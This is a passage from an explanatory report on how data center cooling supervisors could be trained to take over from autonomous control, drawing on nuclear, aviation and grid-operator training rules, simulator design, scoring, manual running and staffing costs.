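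Simulator training probably contributed, but the industry made many other changes in the same years. In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates incident reports. Reports about the sticking valves had not been circulated properly. The NRC required an engineer on each shift to advise the crew. Utilities rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the fault. They also redesigned control panels and added indicators that show whether a relief valve is open.

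That indicator alone might have prevented the accident. The President's Commission blamed deficient training, unclear procedures and poor control room design, and agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room would have helped significantly. The designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and neglected the slow leaks that operators have to manage.

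Nobody ran a comparison that could separate these causes, because every plant got most of the changes within about a decade and no group of plants went without simulators. Shutdown counts are also a poor measure of takeover skill. They fall when pumps become more reliable, and crews at plants with fewer shutdowns get even less real practice.

The Halden results are more direct evidence, though they lack a comparison with untrained crews. Most operators never see a broken steam generator tube at work, yet 13 of the 14 crews isolated the simple one within the limit. That suggests regular simulator practice can keep a crew able to carry out a procedure it never uses on shift. But the crews knew they were in an experiment and that something would fail, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly they would notice a fault on a quiet night. The crews also had trouble with hidden alarms and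 false gauges, as the 747 pilots did when their instruments misled them.

Better procedures and simulators also depend on each other. A utility can try a rewritten emergency procedure on the simulator before using it in the plant, and crews need somewhere to practice it. It may therefore make little sense to ask how much each contributed on its own.

### Reactors that need no operator to stay safe

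The NRC has recently had to decide when a plant may do without operators who can take over. Some new reactor designs cool themselves by natural circulation and need nobody to open a valve or start a pump after a fault. The NRC finalized Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, in March 2026, more than a year before its legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The rules took effect on April 29, 2026, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

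Part 53 creates a class of plant called a *self-reliant-mitigation facility*. To qualify, a design has to meet five criteria, which eCFR sets out in section 53.800:

- The plant meets its safety limits without relying on any human action to control an accident.
- A systematic risk assessment reaches the same conclusion for the whole range of accidents studied.
- The analysis that divides tasks between people and machines gives people no task that safety depends on.
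- No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure requires someone to operate them by hand.
- The backup layers of protection do not depend on an important human action either.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. A reactor that shuts itself down could still fail it if a technician could leave a valve closed, as happened with the backup water supply at Three Mile Island. Designers can meet the criterion with natural processes that nobody can switch off, or with engineered protection against mistakes.

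Plants that qualify can drop individual operator licenses, but the people at the controls still have to train:

| | Plant that relies on its operators | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| License | Personal, renewed every six years | Automatic for anyone employed in the job |
| Repeat exam | At least every 24 months | At an interval the plant proposes and the NRC approves |
| Hands-on practice | On a simulator that matches the plant | On the plant itself or on a simulator that matches it |
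| After a failed exam | Off duty until retrained and retested | Off duty until retrained and retested |

Operators at a self-reliant plant must still be able to shut the reactor down, interpret its data, judge an emergency and direct the staff. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, any simulator they use must meet practically the same fidelity standards as simulators at other plants. The utility must also have a plan to restore their proficiency if it lapses. The NRC therefore does not rely on these operators to keep the public safe, but it does not assume that they will never have to act. No plant has yet run under these rules, so nobody knows how well the operators will keep their skills.

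Another proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors, which range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants design them for remote or autonomous operation, but the section list in the Federal Register (2026) keeps separate licensing requirements for "operator-dependent facilities." An executive order set a November 23, 2026 deadline for the final rule, according to NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). In late October, Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under that order.

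Large reactors already in service keep their control room crews. The NRC proposed another broad overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarizes its 17 main provisions, none of which addresses operator training or simulators.

Whether a data center meets the five criteria depends on what the operator wants to protect. If the aim is to save the equipment, a hall whose chips throttle and whose servers switch themselves off may come close, but someone would still have to show that no override, closed valve or mismatched rack name could disable the protection. If the aim is to keep customers' computing running, the Sydney site fails the fourth criterion, because its chillers stayed off until staff climbed to the roof and reset them.

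A reactor that shuts down safely has met the NRC's goal, even if the utility loses sales. But a data center's owner could meet a version of the NRC's test for equipment damage and still need supervisors who can restart a cooling plant by hand.

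## What a training program for data centers would require

A data center owner who expects supervisors to restart a cooling plant by hand could copy parts of the training programs for pilots and reactor crews, which follow detailed rules. Differences between the jobs limit how much the owner can copy.

### Cockpits, control rooms and data halls

| | Airline cockpit | Nuclear control room | Data center |
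|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | FAA qualifies simulators and requires recurrent training | NRC licenses operators and requires a yearly operating test | No simulator requirement |
| Standard designs | One simulator serves every pilot of an aircraft type | Plants usually have their own simulators | Mixed equipment, though the largest companies repeat designs |
| Pace of change | Occasional revisions from the manufacturer | New fuel every 18 to 24 months | Servers replaced every three to seven years, hall by hall |
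| Crew | Two pilots | At least four licensed operators per shift | A handful, sometimes one technician |
| Time window | Seconds to minutes | Often tens of minutes | Seconds if coolant pumps stop, over an hour for a small shortfall |
| Work away from the screens | Almost none | Mostly done by separate field staff | Done by the same few people |
| Cost of failure | Lives | Public safety and the plant | Usually money |

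The pace of change matters most for the simulator. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) puts the cycle at three to seven years. At that pace, a site with ten halls refits one to three in a typical year, and the simulator does not match each refitted hall until someone updates the model.

In the rest of the training, work away from the screens matters most. *How to train data center facilities teams for emergencies*, a guide from the property services company JLL, gives the example of a breaker that takes two people to move when only one technician is on site. The technician asks a security guard to help, so JLL has both practice the procedure. A simulator that copies only the control screens would leave out the guard's part.

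Nobody has regulated this training because a cooling failure mostly hurts the owner and its customers, who can settle the matter by contract. But large sites can also disturb the electricity grid. On July 22, 2026, about 3.8 GW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid at once. It was the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

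Better-trained supervisors could not have prevented that drop, because operators program many sites to disconnect automatically when the voltage or frequency is disturbed. But a site that switches to its generators may then have to restart its chillers. One grid fault can therefore require many supervisors in the same region to respond within minutes, while they compete for the same repair contractors.

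### The simulator rule for grid operators

The closest regulated precedent comes from the electric grid, where reliability standard PER-005 requires certain grid operators to train for emergencies with simulation technology. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States.

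The rule grew out of the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load, according to FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010). Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working that afternoon without the operators noticing, much as the BMS freezes in the silent run of the Sydney exercise. FERC also records that the blackout task force urged NERC to require that grid operators, supervisors and IT support staff be trained to recognize and respond to abnormal behavior by automatic systems.

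NERC has since dropped its minimum training hours. Its *Operating Personnel Training* (2005) called for at least five days a year of training and drills with realistic simulations of emergencies. The next standard, PER-005-1, required at least 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved its replacement, PER-005-2, which has no minimum but extended training to more kinds of staff.

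NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each company to build its training program in steps. The company lists the real-time tasks on which the grid's reliability depends and reviews the list every year. It develops and delivers training for those tasks and evaluates the program annually. It must also verify at least once that each person can perform each assigned task. If a task changes, the company has six months to verify everyone again.

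The simulator requirement is narrower, covering companies responsible for parts of the grid where exceeding an operating limit could set off widespread outages. Their operators must receive emergency training on "a simulator, virtual technology, or other technology that replicates the operational behavior" of the grid. NERC sets no fidelity test like those for nuclear simulators, and the requirements do not mention failed automation, despite the task force's advice.

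The rule is still current in Canada. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*, a list with entries from 2026, includes PER-005-2. Alberta's next version, AESO's *Operations Personnel Training*, keeps the simulator requirement almost word for word and takes effect in July 2029 at the earliest.

PER-005 has two weaknesses as a model for data centers. It requires a skill to be verified only once, which doesn't detect later decay. In the French study, doctors scored no better than untrained colleagues four years after their course. NERC's rule also mainly covers people who direct the grid from a control center, and it excludes field switching staff and generating plant operators, whose work most resembles a cooling supervisor's.

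Its method is more useful than its minimum requirements. A data center could write a task list, review it yearly and recheck its staff after changes without buying anything.

### New grid standards for data centers

NERC is now writing standards for data centers themselves. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first standards by December 31 and a plan for more by March 1, 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposals in November. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that they would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more.

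The training requirements seem to have shrunk during drafting. Uptime Institute described an early draft under which operators would train staff in grid instructions, refresh that training, report a list of certified employees, and have at least one of them on site during a grid event. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarizes the August drafts. The only training it lists is initial training in spoken operating instructions between two people, such as an order to reduce load.

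FERC's order concerns risks to the grid, so a standard written under it could hardly require supervisors to rehearse a chiller lockout that harms only the site's customers. That requirement would have to come from another law, or from contracts and insurers.

The proposed standards could still help with simulators. According to Meier's summary, they would require owners to give grid planners data for electrical models of their sites, show that the models match the installed equipment, and update the data at least every 13 months. Sites would also have to record the sequence in which their breakers operate. A training simulator could reuse the electrical model, and an instructor could replay a recorded disturbance on it, but the simulator would need a separate model of the cooling plant. The early draft required sites to keep recordings of grid events for only 20 days, but Uptime Institute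 suggests keeping them for at least three years.

### What staff practice now

JLL describes two common ways to rehearse emergency procedures, online modules and mock drills, and a third, virtual reality, that few sites have adopted. In an online module, a trainee clicks through the response to an alarm, and the software corrects each wrong step. In a mock drill, a proctor walks the team through the procedure on site without touching the equipment.

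Mock drills teach operators well where a panel is and who does what. But the temperature does not rise while the team talks, and wrong decisions have no consequences, so neither of the common methods gives practice in diagnosing a fault or stabilizing a plant.

Operators have become less hopeful that AI will make such practice unnecessary. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey of data center managers, 40% named fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from the year before. Its July 2026 report on skill decay identifies diagnostic judgment, situational awareness and confidence during abnormal events as the abilities most at risk. The report relies on interviews and research in other industries because direct research on data centers is limited.

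Uptime Institute also warns that some skills may never develop. A company that uses AI to bring in new hires quickly may teach them only narrow tasks and leave the difficult problems to a few experts. These hires would need a full course before a refresher could help them. The report recommends that operators keep running manual drills with staff of every skill level and role, and treat training as continuous, but it does not specify how often to hold the drills.

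Nobody appears to have published a trial in which data center staff trained on a simulator and were then compared with other staff on a live plant. A large company could run one by assigning half its teams to simulator sessions, then timing every team as it handled the same staged fault, such as a chiller switched off without warning on a mild night.

The Halden crews' times can be used to estimate how many teams a trial would need. The 14 crews took from about 10 to 21 minutes on the simpler fault, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 20% of the average. With that much variation, a trial would need about 18 teams in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in average time. Those 36 teams could come from nine sites with four teams each. An operator with one building could not run such a trial, but several of the companies now building AI campuses could.

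### Simulator duty, manual running or no takeover

Without such a trial, people can reasonably disagree about whether simulator training should be required. Serious failures are too rare for operators to learn from on the job and too dangerous to stage on a live plant, and companies tend to cut training that produces no visible benefit. Other industries have had serious accidents before improving their training. Aviation added stall training only after crashes, and the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island. But a requirement would force thousands of dissimilar sites to buy training whose benefit nobody has measured in this industry, and some would meet it with a generic package that doesn't match their plant.

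Some prefer *manual running*, in which supervisors regularly control the real plant by hand. This avoids relying on a model that could be wrong, and it teaches staff the plant's actual valves and delays. Bainbridge recommended manual running first, and simulators only where it was impossible. It uses little extra energy. Suppose a site with 10 MW of servers uses 1 MW for cooling, and manual control raises that by 10%. Four hours of practice would then use an extra 400 kWh, which costs about $40 at 10 cents per kWh.

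However, manual running mostly gives practice in normal operation, because operators will not let the water in a live hall pass 30°C to show trainees a lockout. The Polish colonoscopy study also raises the possibility that regular work without AI does not keep people as watchful as they were before AI was introduced.

Few people in the industry argue openly for the remaining option, *engineered fallback with no human takeover*, but there is a serious case for it. Liquid-cooled chips can throttle within half a minute of losing their pumps, long before a person could respond. Money spent on training could instead buy cold water storage, backup power for pumps, independent sensors, and controllers that restart chillers without anyone going to the roof. This equipment does not depend on an operator's alertness or memory.

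Software can also reduce the heat. In the London trial that O'Brien describes, a cluster cut its power use in response to 22 live requests from the grid and held some reductions for up to 10 hours. A similar system could respond to a shortage of cooling. AI training is especially suited to this, because a job that regularly saves its progress can stop and resume later.

An engineered fallback requires designers to foresee the fault. In Sydney, the chillers were supposed to restart automatically, but they didn't because a signal was missing, which nobody had expected. Owners who rely on a fallback would also have to accept a shutdown whenever it fails. That may be fine for a research cluster, but it is hard to defend for a hall that runs hospital or payment systems.

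The best choice therefore depends on how much time operators have to respond and what customers can tolerate. Automatic protection should handle any failure that develops in less than a few minutes, regardless of how operators are trained. For slower failures at sites that cannot shut down, a sensible program would use both simulator practice and manual operation, because they serve different purposes.

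### Choosing the tasks

The program could start with a task list, as PER-005 does. For each failure, the site estimates the time window and leaves out tasks that no person could finish in time. What remains might look like this:

| Task | Where to practice it |
|---|---|
| Check a BMS reading against the EPMS and a handheld thermometer | Simulator and ordinary rounds |
| Decide which chillers to restart first | Simulator |
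| Start a chiller by hand | Standby chiller on the live plant |
| Restart pumps and chillers in order after a power cut | Simulator, then a planned live drill |
| Choose which computing to stop | Simulator, with IT staff taking part |
| Isolate a leaking rack by valve and breaker | Walk-through at the equipment |
| Remove overrides and hand control back to the software | End of every period of manual running |

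The training should include IT staff because facilities teams often lack authority over the servers. Both groups should agree in advance on who can approve a shutdown.

### Sessions, scenarios and intervals

Four sessions a year is a reasonable starting point. In the meta-analysis of procedural skills, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice. If the loss is exponential, a supervisor who trains every three months still has about 73% of the gain just before the next session, compared with 53% for training every six months and 28% for training once a year. The exponential curve is an assumption and the average covers many kinds of task, so a site should adjust the interval once it has its own scores. New hires should also repeat the basic restart sequence a week or two after learning it, as the students in the refresher experiments did.

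A four-hour session has room for two scenarios. The first begins with an ordinary hour of monitoring, followed by about 45 minutes of failure and half an hour of debriefing. The second needs less of a lead-in. Over a year this gives eight scenarios, which an instructor could divide as follows:

- three announced failures that look alike but have different causes
- three silent failures, in which a sensor, a data link or the control software gives false information
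- one in which an AI adviser confidently recommends the wrong action
- one in which nothing fails

The pilot and process-plant experiments are the basis for varying the causes and including a separate wrong-advice scenario. Most sessions should include the restart sequence, since people forget ordered steps fastest.

### Scoring

NERC's guidance on PER-005 recommends describing good performance in measurable or observable terms, such as how quickly and accurately someone completes a task. Here the measure is whether the team acts within the time window. In the silent run of the Sydney exercise, the team has to start on the chillers by minute 29. The slowest Halden crew took almost 80% longer than the typical one, so a site that wants its slowest team to succeed should expect a typical team to start by about minute 16.

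Response time alone is not enough to judge a team, because a team can act quickly and still leave everyone else uninformed. *Scenario-Based Virtual Plant Training Assures Emergency Response Competence*, a petroleum industry paper, describes a company that trains control room staff on a cloud-hosted virtual plant. It lists five actions that can decide an emergency in its first minutes: acknowledging alarms, diagnosing conditions, starting protective actions, escalating appropriately and communicating clearly. An instructor can score each action separately to see which one the team needs to practice.

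A poor score should have modest consequences at first. If people lose shifts over a low score, they will rehearse for the test and hide their mistakes in the debrief. Pairing the person with an experienced colleague until a retest protects the plant without discouraging honesty. Each score should apply to one person doing one task, and a change to the task should trigger a new check. PER-005 allows six months for that check, which is too long when a supervisor may need the new valve sequence the same day. A data center should finish the check before the changed equipment carries customers' load.

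### Running the live plant by hand

Each team could also run the cooling plant by hand for four hours once a month. The supervisor would choose the setpoints and how many chillers to run without looking at the software's recommendations. The automatic safety limits would stay on, and a second person would watch the hall temperatures. The team would start in mild weather with light loads. Later sessions should include hot afternoons, when the plant has less spare capacity and responds differently.

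Twice a year the site should also switch off autonomous control without warning the supervisor. This tests whether the fixed sequence takes over as designed and whether anyone notices the change. The manager who arranges the test needs a clear temperature at which to end it.

Live periods can improve the simulator as well. The two models of a 1 MW hall described earlier gave the same results in normal operation, but their heat capacities differed nearly twentyfold. If the team holds back 100 kW of cooling for ten minutes, the hall gains 60,000 kJ. The model that includes the racks predicts a rise of about 0.8°C, and the model that includes only the air predicts almost 17°C. The team can tell which is right from a thermometer within a minute or two and restore full cooling long before the servers are at risk. Because metal absorbs heat slowly, an estimate of heat capacity from the first few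 minutes will be somewhat too low.

Commissioning offers an even better chance to record cooling failures. Before servers arrive, engineers commonly test a new hall with load banks, large electric heaters that imitate the servers' heat. They can stop all the cooling and record what happens without risking anyone's data. Saving those recordings costs almost nothing, and they cover total cooling failures that nobody will stage once the hall is in use.

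### Updating the simulator after each change

A change to the plant should not count as finished until someone has updated the simulator. The technician who replaces a pump, the engineer who edits a control sequence and the IT team that installs new racks would all file their changes in the same work-order system. The simulator's maintainer would then copy over any new BMS screens, update the equipment data, and rerun a few recorded events to check that the model still matches the plant.

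The site could require a new live test for changes that alter a time window by more than about a fifth, such as converting a hall to liquid cooling, which can cut the window from minutes to seconds. Smaller changes, such as swapping servers for similar ones, could require only a data update. If the model is out of date for a hall, the instructor should stop using it for that hall, as the FAA bars training a task on a simulator when a part needed for that task is broken.

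### When the software and the supervisor learn from the same twin

Supervisors could rehearse failures in the same digital twin that a vendor used to train the control agent. This would be convenient, but supervisors are useful as a backup only if they can handle failures that the agent can't. If the twin simulates a failure incorrectly, the agent will mishandle it, and the supervisor who takes over will have learned the same mistake.

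A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a twin is wrong about 10% of failures, and both agent and supervisor mishandle half of the failures it is wrong about. When the twin is right, the agent mishandles 2% and the supervisor 10%. Overall the agent then mishandles 6.8% of failures and the supervisor 14%. But the supervisor is needed only after the agent has failed, and that happens mostly in the cases where the twin is wrong:

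| How the agent and the supervisor trained | Chance that the supervisor fails after the agent has |
|---|---|
| On the same twin | 39% |
| On separate models with half their errors in common | 26% |
| On separate models with unrelated errors | 14% |

The inputs are invented, and with them, an inaccurate digital twin causes about three quarters of the agent's failures. If most real failures come from crashed servers, dead sensors and frozen links instead, sharing a twin does much less harm.

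Separate models and live tests are the usual remedies for the problem, but separate models rarely help as much as the bottom row of the table suggests. Two teams that start from the same outdated drawings or the same manufacturer's pump curves will make some of the same errors. Running two detailed models also doubles the work of keeping them current. It takes less work to train the agent on the detailed twin and the staff on a simpler model whose heat capacity and restart times come from measurements at the site.

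Instructors can also vary the model between sessions. One session might give the hall 30% less heat capacity, and the next a chiller that takes twice as long to start. Trainees would then learn to watch how fast the temperature is rising instead of remembering a number from the twin. This protects against wrong values in the model but not against missing parts, such as an omitted pump signal.

Live tests are the better safeguard against the twin's errors because the real plant does not share them. Once customers have moved in, however, these tests mostly cover mild, partial failures. A lockout that happens only when the water is very hot could therefore stay wrong in every model until it happens in the real plant. Even then, supervisors have an advantage over the agent because they can use evidence from outside the model, such as a handheld thermometer, the sound of a pump or the EPMS. Training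 should reward them for using this evidence.

Talib writes that adopting such twins could shift operators' work toward keeping the models accurate and checking automated decisions. Operators who both maintain a twin and train in it have a reason to look for its errors, but they may also trust it too much because they built it.

### Staffing and who could afford it

If fifteen operators each attend four four-hour sessions a year, the training takes 240 staff-hours. Each operator would get 16 hours, which is twice the simulator time of the 747 pilots, about a sixth of the estimate for nuclear operators, and half of the 32 hours of emergency training that NERC once required.

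Someone must cover operators' shifts while they train. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so three posts take 26,280. If each operator works about 1,800 hours a year after vacations, 15 operators supply 27,000 hours. The remaining 720 hours are enough for the 240 hours of training, but they also have to cover illness and vacancies. A site that already depends on overtime would pay for all 240 hours at overtime rates.

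Operators' time would be about a third of the labor. Five teams of three would need 20 four-hour sessions a year, or 240 operator hours. One instructor would run the plant model while another played the customers and managers on the phone, which adds 160 hours. Preparing eight scenarios at 20 hours each adds another 160, as does updating the model for two refitted halls at 80 hours each. Under these assumptions, the program takes 720 hours a year, about 40% of a full-time job. Nuclear plants face a similar burden. *Improving Training Quality and Efficacy using Virtual Reality Technology*, from the utilities' research institute EPRI, calls training a potentially significant cost driver that takes substantial time from trainees and instructors.

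At $75 an hour, 720 hours of labor cost $54,000 a year, excluding the software and the first version of the model. A site whose outages cost $100,000 each would have to prevent about one every two years to recover that, which seems unlikely if takeovers are rare. If an outage costs $1 million, preventing one in 18 years is enough. On labor costs alone, a full program is therefore hard to justify for a small site with tolerant customers and easy to justify for a large one.

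A company with ten sites of the same design could share scenarios and model updates among them, which would lower the labor per site from 720 hours to about 430. It could also pool the sites' scores, which would provide far more information about rare mistakes than scores from four or five teams.

Operators of mid-sized sites could share a simulator at an equipment maker or a regional training center, provided the instructors adapt the exercises to each site's procedures. Three Mile Island showed the danger of training on a console that differs from the operators' own. For smaller operators, a useful minimum would be mock drills at the equipment, a monthly period of manual operation, and a simple computer model of the chilled water loop. A spreadsheet is enough for the heat balance, and an instructor can hide a false sensor reading in it. Supervisors would not learn their own screens this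 way, but they could practice comparing readings and working out how much time they have left.
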